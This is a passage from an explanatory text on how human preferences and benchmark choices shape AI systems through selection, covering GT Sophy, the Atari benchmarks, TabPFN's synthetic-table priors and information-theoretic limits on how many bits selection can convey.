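Human preferences entered this procedure in two ways. The automatic filter counted collisions, so a preference about conduct helped eliminate candidates that nobody had watched. The committee and the test drivers then judged the few that remained, and could notice faults that no formula covered. To ask for a driving style that the earlier steps had removed, they would have had to send the team back to train more agents.

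The procedure was much simpler for time trials, in which a car drives alone and only speed matters. The team measured lap times throughout training and kept the checkpoint with the fastest lap, without needing a committee to choose.

In Nature's *Peer Review File* for the GT Sophy paper, one referee objected that human expertise had entered almost everywhere, including the final choice of a version, and that this did not fit the idea of an agent that learns only from its environment. The developers replied that they had found human judgment necessary because the agent had to satisfy a vague standard of sportsmanship and race people, who drive differently from the AI agents it trained against. They had some rough measures of good conduct and the impressions of a few very good drivers, but admitted that the criteria remained subjective.

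Another referee called the multistage selection "quite crucial" to the system's success. The developers supported this view, telling the referees that the last version trained was usually not the best.

Sony AI published one comparison that is relevant to the value of picking agents by hand. The developers trained five new agents in the same way as the October version but used the last checkpoint of each run instead of selecting one. These agents raced in teams of four against the October version, with 19.5 points counting as a tie. They did better, and caused fewer suspect collisions, than agents that had trained with worse opponents. However, the comparison was meant to test training opponents, so it did not include hand-picked agents from the same five runs.

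A related test suggests that selection added little to the score. When Wurman and colleagues raced agents trained by the October method against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, the agents averaged 19.73 points, almost exactly a tie. Typical agents from a good training method were apparently not far behind a carefully chosen version. But points from races between AI agents leave out much of what the committee and the test drivers were looking for, such as whether a version was pleasant to race against or would cope with a nervous human driver at the first corner.

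### From a lost race to a permanent test

GT Sophy led the July event 40 points to 38 before the last race, which counted double. The human team won that race 48 to 30 and so won the event. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) explains how the developers worked out what had gone wrong.

One car had spun off the track. According to the logs, it had switched mid-corner from a network trained to drive alone to one trained to drive in traffic, which could not handle the car at that speed. The developers replaced the two networks with a single deeper one.

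The second problem was harder to see. GT Sophy could lap faster than the two leading human drivers but failed to catch them. One clue was that the car that had spun off later drove the fastest lap of the night, when it was alone. The developers suspected that the presence of a car far ahead was slowing the agents down, so they built a test with an opponent about 60 metres in front. The agents slowed down in the test too. The developers then found that the training data contained very few situations with an opponent at that distance.

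The third problem appeared on the last lap. One of GT Sophy's cars had just overtaken Tomoaki Yamanaka, a champion player, when Yamanaka attacked again. The agent braked and let him through. Its training opponents had rarely been fast enough to fight back, so it had little experience of defending a position.

The team turned both weaknesses into tests. Every later candidate had to avoid slowing down unnecessarily behind a distant car on all three tracks. Another test recreated Yamanaka's attack and checked the agent for braking and timidity, and the team discarded versions that failed it. The tests ran automatically, but people had chosen what to test after watching people race, so one driver's manoeuvre became a standard for many later agents.

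The new tests alone do not explain GT Sophy's 104–52 win in the October rematch, because the developers also changed its network, inputs and training in the 111 days between the events. A single event is also weak evidence, as the developers acknowledged in the correspondence that Nature published. Their own trials provided better evidence, with the October versions consistently beating those from July. This confirms that the changes worked as a whole, but does not show what the tests contributed.

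### Human taste and winning

OpenAI Five's documented style came almost entirely from optimizing for winning, or for the rewards that stood in for it. Its developers tried to correct one habit they disliked, crowding into a single lane, but the correction turned out to be largely unnecessary. Dota 2 has no penalty for ugly play, so a version that won more games was better.

GT Sophy's speed and racing lines also came from formal scores, mostly lap times. Its ability to catch a distant car and hold a position under attack came from the goal of winning, since the team began testing for it because of a defeat. But these tests contained some information about human skill, because they covered the situations in which expert drivers had beaten the agent, and versions that were ready for that kind of opponent scored better.

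The developers selected a restrained agent to suit human taste. They removed ramming and hard blocking, which could help it keep its place, because drivers and stewards objected. The clearest example is the start at the Circuit de la Sarthe, where eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight corner. Starts among AI agents went fairly smoothly, but with human drivers there was always some bumping. Wurman and colleagues tried many variations until the test drivers accepted one as a good starter. In the October race, GT Sophy used this version for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

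Driving politely seems to have done little harm to GT Sophy's results. Right after the official race, the same drivers raced GT Sophy again, this time with the polite starter in control throughout, and the results were similar. However, the test drivers' approval did not guarantee a clean start. In the official race, the GT Sophy car in first position collided with a human driver at the first corner and dropped to last place, but recovered to win.

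The preference for good conduct also affected what later agents learned, because the developers picked well-behaved agents from earlier experiments as training opponents. According to Sony AI, agents that trained against accident-prone opponents became too timid, apparently because they had learned to expect any nearby car to hit them. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions.

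Taste became more important once GT Sophy was a commercial product. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes version 2.1, released in March 2025, which players can race against in cars and on tracks they choose. The developers worked with Polyphony Digital to balance its behaviour so that races would be enjoyable and challenging for both beginners and experts. The fastest version is no longer necessarily the one people will enjoy racing, so the developers can't identify the best version from lap times alone.

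## What do human-chosen benchmarks pass on to systems trained on games and synthetic data?

GT Sophy's developers could ask test drivers to judge the last few candidates, but many research teams instead compare versions on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can shape a system that never trains on its tasks, because teams keep the designs that score well and later teams build on them. The people who choose the tasks therefore influence which designs teams keep.

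### How people chose the Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a benchmark made of games for the Atari 2600, a console released in 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) to test whether one program could learn many different tasks without special adjustments for each. They chose commercial games because these were varied, interesting enough to represent situations met in practice, and created by an independent party, so that researchers could not favour their own methods.

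To pick the test games, the researchers started from the 381 titles that Wikipedia listed in July 2012. They kept those that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, ran on their software, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They then drew 50 at random from the remaining 123. The random draw kept the researchers' tastes out of the last step, but requiring a Wikipedia page brought in other people's, since somebody had to find a game interesting enough to write about. The games were also commercial titles designed for human players, so the benchmark could not include one that no person could follow. A later review, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), counts it as an advantage that people find the games interesting and challenging.

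Bellemare and colleagues used five other games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) to choose the learning rate, the exploration rate and several other settings. They then ran the programs on the 50 test games. A program still learned each game separately, over 5,000 rounds of play, so the tuning games passed on settings and design choices but no learned parameters.

This arrangement exposed a method that suited the tuning games too well. The researchers compared five ways of describing the game to the learning algorithm. One of them, DISCO, detected objects and sorted them into classes. Its designers had noticed that games often contain only a few kinds of object, and they gave two of the tuning games as examples, Freeway, which has only chickens and cars, and Seaquest, which has six kinds. DISCO did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on unseen ones.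 A simpler method, BASS, recorded only which colours appeared where, singly and in pairs. Over all 55 games, DISCO was significantly better than BASS in 5 and significantly worse in 48.

Some of the methods also used a little human data directly. They separated moving objects from the background using sample screens from play that began with a person's recorded moves and continued with random ones.

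### The human-normalised score

A thousand points may be a triumph in one Atari game and a poor result in another, so researchers need a common scale before they can average scores. Bellemare and colleagues give a general formula that places a score between a low and a high reference value. In the human-normalised version, random play is the low reference and a person's score is the high one:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

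Random play counts as 0% and a human player's score as 100%. In the game H.E.R.O., random play averaged 712 points and a beginner who had never played Atari games averaged 6,087. BASS averaged 6,459, so its score on this scale is (6,459 − 712) ÷ (6,087 − 712) = 1.07, or 107%.

Within a single game, the formula cannot change which of two programs is ahead, as long as the human beginner beat random play. In an average over several games, it sets how much each game counts. The beginner outscored random play by 5,375 points in H.E.R.O. but by only 48 in Seaquest, so one point in Seaquest counts as much as 112 in H.E.R.O.

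The scores Bellemare and colleagues published show what could happen if their programs were ranked this way, although they did not rank them like this themselves. LSH, another of their five methods, gives similar descriptions to screens that look alike.

| Game | Random play | Beginner | BASS | LSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 620 | 860 | 987 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 156 | 665 | 509 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 6,087 | 6,459 | 3,836 |
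| Zaxxon | 0 | 820 | 2,069 | 3,365 |

BASS wins over these four games, averaging 423% to LSH's 379%. If a more practised person had played Seaquest and scored 1,000, LSH would win with an average of 181% to BASS's 148%, although neither program had changed. In a fifth game, Boxing, the beginner did slightly worse than random play, so the formula gives the best program a score of −4,500%.

Such a score is a crude measure of human skill because it reduces each game to one number, which reflects how far somebody got but not how they played. Bellemare and colleagues also warned that people often play without trying to maximise their score, and that they bring knowledge from outside the game.

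Researchers have since moved towards reporting the median over all games. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) explains that a few games, such as Atlantis, can dominate the mean because programs score orders of magnitude higher than people in them. The median reduces this problem, but the human scores still determine which game ends up in the middle.

### How much does the choice of tasks change the ranking?

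Dehghani and colleagues tested how the choice of tasks affects rankings on several benchmarks. SuperGLUE has eight language tasks, which gives 70 possible sets of four. Ranking more than 55 models on each set produced six different winners. The researchers also ranked seven methods that learn Atari games from recorded play, first by median human-normalised score over 46 games and then on each game separately. The correlation between the overall ranking and the single-game rankings averaged 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A correlation of 0.49 means that about a quarter of all pairs of methods swap places.

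A single game is a very small benchmark, so the Atari result exaggerates the effect of replacing a few of the 46 games. The SuperGLUE result is more realistic, since a committee could easily have chosen four of those tasks instead of eight.

The choice of tasks can also favour one architecture. In GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, seven of the eight tasks involve judging how two or more pieces of text relate to each other. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this suits Transformers, a type of network that can compare the pieces directly, and that other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged research on different designs. They did not test this argument, but residual networks came to be used in AlphaGo Zero through the same process.

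More recent work on AI agents separates the effect of the tasks from that of the scoring rule. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two leaderboards for agents that make software run faster. Eight submissions appear on both, and the leaderboards disagree about which submission is better in 9 of the 28 possible pairs. Rescoring one benchmark's results with a rule like the other's reduced the disagreements to 6, so the rest must have other causes, such as the tasks themselves. Rescoring the second benchmark's results with a rule like the first's made the agreement worse.

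Using fewer tasks of the same kind usually does less damage. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that 15 randomly chosen tasks per benchmark gave an average rank correlation of 0.932 with the full results. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a lower average of 0.816 for random subsets, which sometimes fell to 0.54. Choosing only the hardest tasks gave 0.638, because tasks that every agent fails do not help rank the agents. A person who picks hard tasks can therefore distort the ranking more than a random draw usually does.

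Rankings also depend on how researchers set up and tune the methods. Dehghani and colleagues found that some Atari papers end a training game when the program loses a life and others only when the game is over, and that some use 49 games and others 57. Some teams tune their settings separately for every game. (Dehghani and colleagues list the original Atari paper among those that tuned on the whole suite, but Bellemare and colleagues describe tuning on five games only.)

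Competition for high scores may increase how much tuning methods need. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines several ways of rescaling the advantage, a training signal that measures how much better an action turned out than expected. These techniques improved performance but also made it depend more on the hyperparameters. A benchmark that reports only the best tuned score would favour them, and their users would have more tuning decisions to make in the outer loop.

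### Synthetic tables and real scores

When the training data are synthetic, people can use a benchmark to adjust the program that generates them. The best-documented case is TabPFN, a network that predicts one column of a table from the others, such as a diagnosis from test results. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, trained the first version on about 9.2 million artificial tables and no real ones. Their main generator makes a table as follows:

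1. It draws a random diagram of causes and effects, in which arrows connect a number of variables.
2. It gives each variable a random formula for computing its value from its causes, plus some noise.
3. It picks some variables as the table's columns and another as the label to predict.
4. It runs the whole diagram once for every row.

During training, the network sees some rows with their labels and has to predict the labels of others. After millions of tables it can do the same for a real table without any further training. In mathematical terms, it learns to approximate

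p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ

Here D is the set of labelled rows, x is a new row and y is its label. Each φ is one mechanism that might have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all possible mechanisms. A mechanism gets more weight the better it fits the labelled rows, p(D | φ), and the more often the generator produces it, p(φ). The developers set this last factor, called the prior, through their choice of generator, and if they change the generator, the network will make different predictions about real tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a newer group of such models, states that the network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the generator's output.

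Hollmann and colleagues used 150 real tables from OpenML, a public collection, to choose the generator's settings. The tables cover subjects such as hepatitis, breast cancer, wine and house prices in Boston. The developers looked at properties such as how strongly the columns were correlated and how the labels were distributed, and set the generator's ranges accordingly, with a preference for simple mechanisms. They also ran their models on these tables to test new ideas, but kept the 30 tables for the main test separate. They chose the learning rate by score, keeping whichever of three values gave the lowest final error on synthetic tables.

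Replacing an earlier generator based on random neural networks with the cause-and-effect generator raised the average score on the real test tables from 0.865 to 0.881. (The score, ROC AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) According to Hollmann and colleagues, this improvement is larger than TabPFN's lead over all but two of the individual methods and systems they compared it with. However, the experiment measures the value of a new kind of generator, not the value of fitting its settings to the 150 tables.

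For the next version, described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, the developers automated the choice with a random search over the generator's settings. For each configuration, they trained a network on a single graphics processor and scored it on real development tables. They kept the best configurations and trained the final models on about 130 million synthetic tables each. The development tables served the same purpose as the validation photographs in the bird example, and helped determine which synthetic tables the network learned from.

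People also changed the generator after studying failures. The first TabPFN did badly on tables with many irrelevant columns, and Hollmann and colleagues suggested adding more such columns to the synthetic data. The next version's generator can produce columns unrelated to the label, and that version performed well on tables with irrelevant columns. Its architecture had also changed, so the generator may not account for all of the improvement. For *TabPFN-3* (2026), developers improved the generator's wave-like patterns because an earlier version had done poorly on rapid oscillations, and they added spatial and temporal structure because many real tables contain coordinates or rows collected over time.

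Other teams use real tables to choose between whole generators. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Mitra*, selected a mixture of generators partly by how well the resulting models performed on real tables. *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares generators directly by training the same small network on each one's output and testing it on real tables about subjects such as bank customers and phishing websites. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) reports that a generator with more realistic dependencies between columns produced better models.

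These scores are human-referenced by the definitions used here, because people collected the tables and chose which to include. They mostly pass on information about the task, such as how often columns are correlated or values are missing. Nobody could reconstruct a patient's record from the generator's settings. But the tables also reflect human interests. People keep records about illness, credit and customers, so developers fit their generators to the patterns in those records.

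Synthetic tables can also replace real ones in the outer loop. In *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), hyperparameters for conventional prediction methods worked better when chosen on 4,000 synthetic tables than on 182 real ones, with the same total number of trials, although real tables were individually more useful. The choice of generator mattered little, and even the first TabPFN's was competitive. This suggests that developers could do much of their tuning without real data, but some human influence would remain, since the first TabPFN's generator had been fitted to real tables.

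### Fractals and cellular automata

Researchers have also trained image-recognition networks on pictures generated by a formula. *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021) introduced FractalDB, a collection of fractals, intricate patterns made by repeating a few simple geometric operations. A random search finds sets of operations, and each set defines a category. The generator varies the pattern to produce many images per category, so no one has to label them by hand. The researchers chose fractals because simple equations can produce complex patterns that resemble natural objects, so the choice reflects a human idea about what the visible world is like.

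The standard FractalDB has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each. According to *Scaling Backwards* (2024), networks trained first on these images do about as well on some later tasks as networks trained first on large collections of real photographs. A set of only 1,000 fractal images did as well as the full million or better. Researchers needed results on later tasks to find this out, and those tasks usually involve photographs that people have labelled. Before such a test, the network also trains on labelled photographs from the new task, so it receives human data directly, and "without natural images" describes only the first stage of training.

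Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update in steps by the same local rule. In their version, each cell of a 12-by-12 grid has one of ten states, and a small random neural network computes the cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Every sequence follows a different rule, so a model must infer the rule from earlier steps to predict the next one.

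The researchers controlled the complexity of this data with gzip, a common file-compression program. A sequence that shrinks to 25% of its size is regular and predictable, while one that shrinks only to 60% is more chaotic. They compared four bands of complexity by training models on each and then on human-written text or code. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The best band was 50% and above for web text and 30–40% for code. The human-written material follows a similar pattern, with web text compressing to 60–70% of its size and code to 32%.

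The gzip ratio is a formal measure, but the researchers learned which ratio to prefer by testing on things people had written. Choosing one of four bands conveys at most two bits of information, and here those bits reflect roughly how repetitive human writing is in general, not what any text means.

With suitable settings, the automata reduced perplexity by about 4–6% in the larger models compared with ordinary training alone. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9% when the models had 32 attempts at each. Lee and colleagues also varied the number of cell states. Automata with two states kept improving results as they added more data, while the gains from ten or fifteen states levelled off. Both the complexity of the automata and the number of cell states therefore had to be calibrated against human material.

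These language models still learned language from human text. In one experiment, they trained on 164 million tokens (units of data) from automata and then on 9 billion tokens of web text, more than fifty times as many. Lee and colleagues hope that synthetic data will eventually replace most of this text, but they have not yet shown that it can.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The title of *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes its method as self-play reasoning with "zero data". A language model proposes a task involving a short computer program, such as predicting the program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or writing a program that fits some examples. Software runs the code to check that the task is valid and to establish the right answer. The model then tries to solve the task and learns from the result. People supply none of the tasks or answers for this stage.

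However, the first line of the published algorithm requires a pretrained base language model. Such a model can write programs and understand tasks because it has already been trained directly on a vast amount of human-written text and code. Much of what it knows about people also comes from that training. "Zero data" is therefore accurate only for the additional stage of training.

The "zero" in AlphaGo Zero was a stronger claim than the one in Absolute Zero, because it covered all of the program's training. TabPFN is closer to AlphaGo Zero, since the first version's parameters came entirely from synthetic tables. Real tables influenced it through the choice of generator for the synthetic ones.

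## How many bits can selection carry at most?

When people influence a system only by choosing among versions of it, the number of versions limits how much information they can convey. Information theory gives upper limits for a single choice, for picking the best of many random candidates, and for a long series of choices. These limits hold whatever the reasons for the choices, so they apply to what selection can convey about human skill or taste.

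### A single choice

Choosing one of N candidates carries at most log₂ N bits, which is one bit for two candidates and three for eight. GT Sophy's developers had thousands of checkpoints to choose from. Their whole selection procedure could convey at most about 10 bits if there were 1,000 checkpoints and about 13 if there were 10,000, since ten times as many candidates add only 3.3 bits.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this limit in *Probe with Participation Trophies* for a case in which the choice is the only possible source of information. They trained language models on arithmetic problems and assigned rewards by coin toss, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. If someone then checks eight finished models against the correct answers and keeps the best, that choice adds at most three bits of information about those answers.

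Three bits can still make a large difference. One of these models solved 13.5% of the problems before training. Across eight separate training runs with random rewards, the average final score was about 40% and the best was 77.5%, so keeping the best run instead of an average one gains about 37 percentage points. As Mao and colleagues point out, a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one, so limiting how much information selection carries does not limit how much it can improve the result.

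Most real choices carry fewer than log₂ N bits because some candidates are more likely to win than others. The average information in a choice is its entropy, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all candidates, where p is each candidate's chance of winning. If one of eight candidates wins 90% of the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the choice carries only 0.75 bits on average.

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) uses the same quantity to study analysts who look through many results and report the most striking one. An analyst who decides in advance which result to report uses no information from the results. One who picks at random among the ten best of 1,000 equally promising options uses log₂(1,000 ÷ 10), or 6.6 bits, instead of the 10 bits needed to pick the best.

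### The best of N random candidates

Researchers usually measure best-of-N selection by how far it shifts the distribution of outputs. They compare how likely each output is with and without selection, and average the logarithm of the ratio over the selected outputs. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can be worked out in three steps:

1. Rank all possible outputs by score and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that a single random output is equally likely to land anywhere.
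2. The best of N outputs lands below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of landing at u by N × uᴺ⁻¹.
3. The average of ln(N × uᴺ⁻¹) over the selected outputs is ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u). For the best of N, the average of ln u is −1/N.

The shift is therefore at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

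| Candidates | Limit for identifying the winner (bits) | Limit for the shift in outputs (bits) | Highest chance of beating a fresh candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 89% |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 99.9% |

The shift is smaller than log₂ N because a single random output is sometimes excellent by luck, so selection only makes good outputs more common. The last column of the table comes from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which proves that the selected output beats a fresh one at most N/(N + 1) of the time.

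The formula for the shift is only an upper limit, although many earlier papers treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a score that prefers 1. With 16 candidates, the selected output is almost certainly 1. Going from a 50% chance to near certainty is a shift of about one bit, and adding candidates cannot raise it above one bit. The formula gives 2.6 bits for 16 candidates and keeps growing as more are added.

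The formula is close to exact when the same output is very unlikely to come up twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit in a different way. For trained networks, the formula's accuracy depends on what counts as an output. It is nearly exact if the output is the whole network, because two training runs almost never end with identical parameters. But if the output is only whether a racing agent rams other cars, and half the candidates do, selection can carry at most one bit, however many candidates there are.

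### A series of choices

In adaptive selection, developers see some scores before they decide what to try next. The candidates don't all exist at the start, so there is no fixed N to put into the formula. The limit comes from the scores instead, because k scores of b bits each carry at most k × b bits.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the reasoning behind this limit for analysts who test one idea after another on the same validation data. If the answers so far total k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the data can lead the analyst to at most 2ᵏ different next steps.

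Suppose a developer builds a new version every day for 20 days, and each evening a panel says only whether it is better than the last. The 20 verdicts can carry at most 20 bits, enough to lead the project to any of about a million designs. If the developer had built all 20 versions first and let the panel pick one, the choice would have carried at most 4.3 bits. A more detailed daily verdict, such as a whole-number score from 0 to 100, could carry up to 6.7 bits, or 133 bits over the 20 days.

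Answers carry less information when they are predictable. Dwork and colleagues observe that if an analyst's ideas nearly always pass the check, a short list of the exceptions is enough to record the whole exchange. The analyst has then learned little about the data, even after many tests.

People also decide when to stop, so the number of rounds can convey information too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for messages in general. A message of fixed length can't carry more information than it has bits, but if the length may depend on what the sender wants to convey, the average length can be slightly below the information carried. By the paper's formula, conveying 100 bits of information takes a message of at least 92 bits on average. This difference is small, so k × b remains a good guide even when k is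 not fixed in advance.

### The narrowest step

The scores may contain far more information than reaches the system. By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If judges influence a system only through a score, the system can't contain more information about the judges than the score does. If the score influences the system only through a few settings, the system can't contain more information about the judges than those settings do. The step that can carry the least information therefore limits the whole chain.

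Tuning AlphaGo's formula for dividing its thinking time meant choosing four numbers. One of them, the move at which the program should think longest, was a whole number from 1 to 250, so it could hold at most 8 bits. If the tuning program chose each of the other three from about a thousand distinguishable values, they could hold 10 bits each. On that assumption, tuning could add at most 38 bits to the formula, however many games the program played.

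### Counting the bits in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's evaluator also reduced each 400-game match to a decision to accept or reject the checkpoint, which carries at most one bit. The win count could have carried up to 8.6 bits, because it has 401 possible values (there are no draws). The three-day run had about 700 checkpoints and the 40-day run about 3,100, so the evaluator could contribute at most about 700 bits to the first program and 3,100 to the second.

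These figures assume that every decision was as unpredictable as a coin toss. If only one checkpoint in ten had passed, the 700 decisions would have carried at most about 330 bits.

Tuning the search settings returned more information per trial. Chen and colleagues ran 50-game trials on earlier versions of AlphaGo. Each trial had 51 possible win counts, so it could return at most log₂ 51, or about 5.7 bits, and 300 trials could return about 1,700 bits. But the program tuned at most ten settings, and if each could take a thousand distinguishable values, the final recommendation could hold about 100 bits. Silver and colleagues do not say how many settings they tuned for AlphaGo Zero, but a similar number would give a similar limit.

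Much of a short trial's result is luck. When two versions are equally strong, the win count over 50 games still varies enough to carry 3.9 bits on average, and none of those bits reflect playing strength. Russo and Zou show that when someone simply picks the highest score, that score exceeds the winner's true value by at most σ × √(2I) on average, where σ measures the noise in each score and I is the information used by the choice, in nats. If 300 settings were all equally good, the top score could overstate its setting's true win rate by up to 24 percentage points on average. AlphaGo's tuning program reduced this risk by drawing on all the trials at once.

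AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run started again from random parameters, and its documented link to the shorter run was the re-tuning of the search settings. Those settings could carry only about 100 bits, whatever the first 700 decisions contained. Together with the 3,100 decisions of its own evaluator, the 40-day program could receive about 3,200 bits from these sources, or 400 bytes, enough to store 400 characters of plain text. By comparison, the winners of its 29 million self-play games could carry up to 29 million bits.

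### How much of this concerns people?

Almost none of those 3,200 bits can be about people, because both the evaluator and the tuning program used game results. Anyone with the rules of Go, the program's code and the random numbers it used could replay every match and reach the same decisions without knowing anything about human players.

To separate information about people's preferences from everything else, it helps to define it as

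preference information = I(chosen system; judges' preferences | task)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression measures how much more someone who already knows everything about the task can learn about what the judges like by examining the chosen system.

We can apply the definition by imagining the same task, candidates and random numbers, but judges with different tastes. If these judges would always choose the same system as the original judges, the choice contains no preference information, however many candidates there were. Otherwise, it contains some.

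Suppose two racing agents have reached the final test. One yields easily and the other defends its position hard. The panel choosing between them is equally likely to consist of strict drivers or drivers who enjoy contact. If strict panels always choose the first agent and the others always choose the second, the choice reveals one bit about the panel's taste. If each kind of panel chooses its expected favourite 90% of the time, the choice reveals 0.53 bits. If one agent is so slow that both kinds of panel reject it, the choice reveals that the judges noticed a fact about the task but nothing about their taste.

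Mao and colleagues turn this thought experiment into a proof for their random-reward training. They compare two runs with the same starting model and random draws but different standards for a correct answer. The two runs are identical at every step because the standard affects neither the training data nor any decision. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's 400-game evaluation matches would have ended the same way whether its developers had preferred bold attacking play or quiet territorial play.

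The developers chose the evaluator's rule, and that choice could in principle carry information about them. If they picked the 55% threshold from the whole percentages between 50 and 99, the choice could carry at most 5.6 bits. But the threshold guards against lucky wins, which is a statistical precaution that would make sense to people regardless of their taste in Go. Rewarding every win equally, whatever the margin, has more to do with taste. If the developers chose between that and giving larger wins a larger reward, the choice carried at most one bit.

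A fair test must therefore replace everyone whose preferences could have affected the selection, including the people who chose the scores. Replacing only GT Sophy's test drivers, for example, would miss the preferences of the people who decided that the automatic filter should count collisions.

A similar test for information about human skill is whether the selection would change if people of different ability had set the baseline. If a more practised player had set the baseline for Seaquest, the ranking of two Atari programs by average score would have reversed. A team choosing between those programs by that average could therefore have passed on up to one bit about how well a beginner plays.

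Under this definition, a preference that every possible judge shares counts for zero bits, because replacing one judge with another never changes the choice. If all racing drivers object to ramming, a panel of them reveals nothing new by rejecting an agent that rams. The preference counts only if the possible judges include people who might want ramming, such as demolition derby organisers. The number of bits therefore depends on who is considered a possible judge.

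Marklund and colleagues use a closely related measure. They consider a designer with complete preferences over outcomes and an AI system that pursues an imperfect substitute for them, and measure the mutual information between the two. A substitute built from a k-bit message can contain at most k bits about the designer's preferences. By the data-processing inequality, a system that learns about those preferences only through the substitute can't contain more than k bits about them either.

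Selection that conveys only a few bits about people can produce a system that contains thousands of bits about its task. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, in a simple model with n situations and m possible actions in each, the best fixed rule for acting contains n × log₂ m bits about its environment. With 10,000 situations and four actions, that is 20,000 bits.

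### Proposing and choosing

The limits on a choice count what the choosers add once the candidates exist. They do not count what the candidates already contain. For a single choice, the full limit has two parts:

information in the chosen system ≤ information in the candidates + log₂ N

In the random-reward experiment, the candidates contained no information about the correct answers before selection, because training never used those answers. In most projects, people design the candidates, which can contain far more information than selection adds. For example, one bit is enough to choose between a Go program trained from random moves and one trained on expert games. If the program trained on expert games is chosen, the system contains a great deal of information about how people play, but nearly all of it was there before the choice.

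Even in the random-reward experiment, Mao and colleagues made some choices before the main study. They used 1,224 exploratory runs with 34 configurations to choose the learning rate and another setting. Picking one of 34 configurations can carry up to 5.1 bits, separate from the three bits for choosing among eight final runs. Their proof takes the training procedure as given and, they write, "does not erase that history".

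People also proposed much of the structure that AlphaGo's tuning program used. The formula for dividing thinking time extended one that Go programmers had published in 2010. The 38-bit limit covers the four numbers that the tuning program filled in, but not the idea that thinking time should rise to a peak and then fall, or the knowledge of tournament clocks that went into the formula.

A proposal can also turn out to be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues suspected that the balance between the value network and rollouts should depend on how often the search had visited a position, so they included a term for this in the formula. Tuning on game results set that term to zero, which removed it from the formula. When they instead rewrote the formula around move 150, the new version kept the human contribution, and tuning supplied only its numbers.

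The same distinction applies to the network's design. AlphaGo Zero's developers compared four designs, and choosing one of four carries at most two bits. Those two bits do not include the years of work on image recognition that had produced residual networks. That contribution could be counted by description length, the number of bits needed to specify the design to an informed reader.

The information in comments is harder to measure than the information in choices. If GT Sophy's test drivers had only been able to pick one of five finalists, they could have conveyed at most 2.3 bits. But before the July race they complained about aggressive driving. That complaint conveyed far more than a pass or fail would have, because the developers learned from it what to change. It influenced the next set of candidates before anyone chose among them, so the log₂ N for the later choice does not include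 it.

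## How many bits has selection been estimated to carry in practice?

Real selection may carry much less information than the upper limits calculated so far. Researchers have estimated the actual amount mainly in image recognition, where many teams choose between systems by their scores on the same test photographs. They wanted to know whether published scores were still reliable, not how much human judgment the systems contained, but one of their methods produces a count in bits and can also be applied to AlphaGo Zero.

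### Training on the test set by accident

The textbook advice is to collect new test data whenever earlier results have influenced a design. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that new data are expensive, so people often reuse the old test set, for example to tune parameters. The test set then serves as validation data, and over the years the designs people keep may become suited to its particular items.

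When developers score t models on a test with N items, the largest error among the scores grows like √(log t ÷ N) if they design every model before seeing any score. If they see each score before designing the next model, the largest error can grow much faster, like √(t ÷ N).

For example, suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The luckiest will score about 51.6%. But a developer who sees the scores just once can reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 1,000 on each question. The combined model will score about 60% on this test and about 50% on any new one.

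The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Most researchers test their models on the same 50,000 of its photographs. *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning* (Arora, 2021) gives an estimate that 10 to 100 million models have been tested on them. Leaving out constant factors, the scores of ten million models designed in advance would be off by about 2 percentage points. For models designed one after another, the formula gives an error of more than 100 points, so in the worst case the scores would be uninformative.

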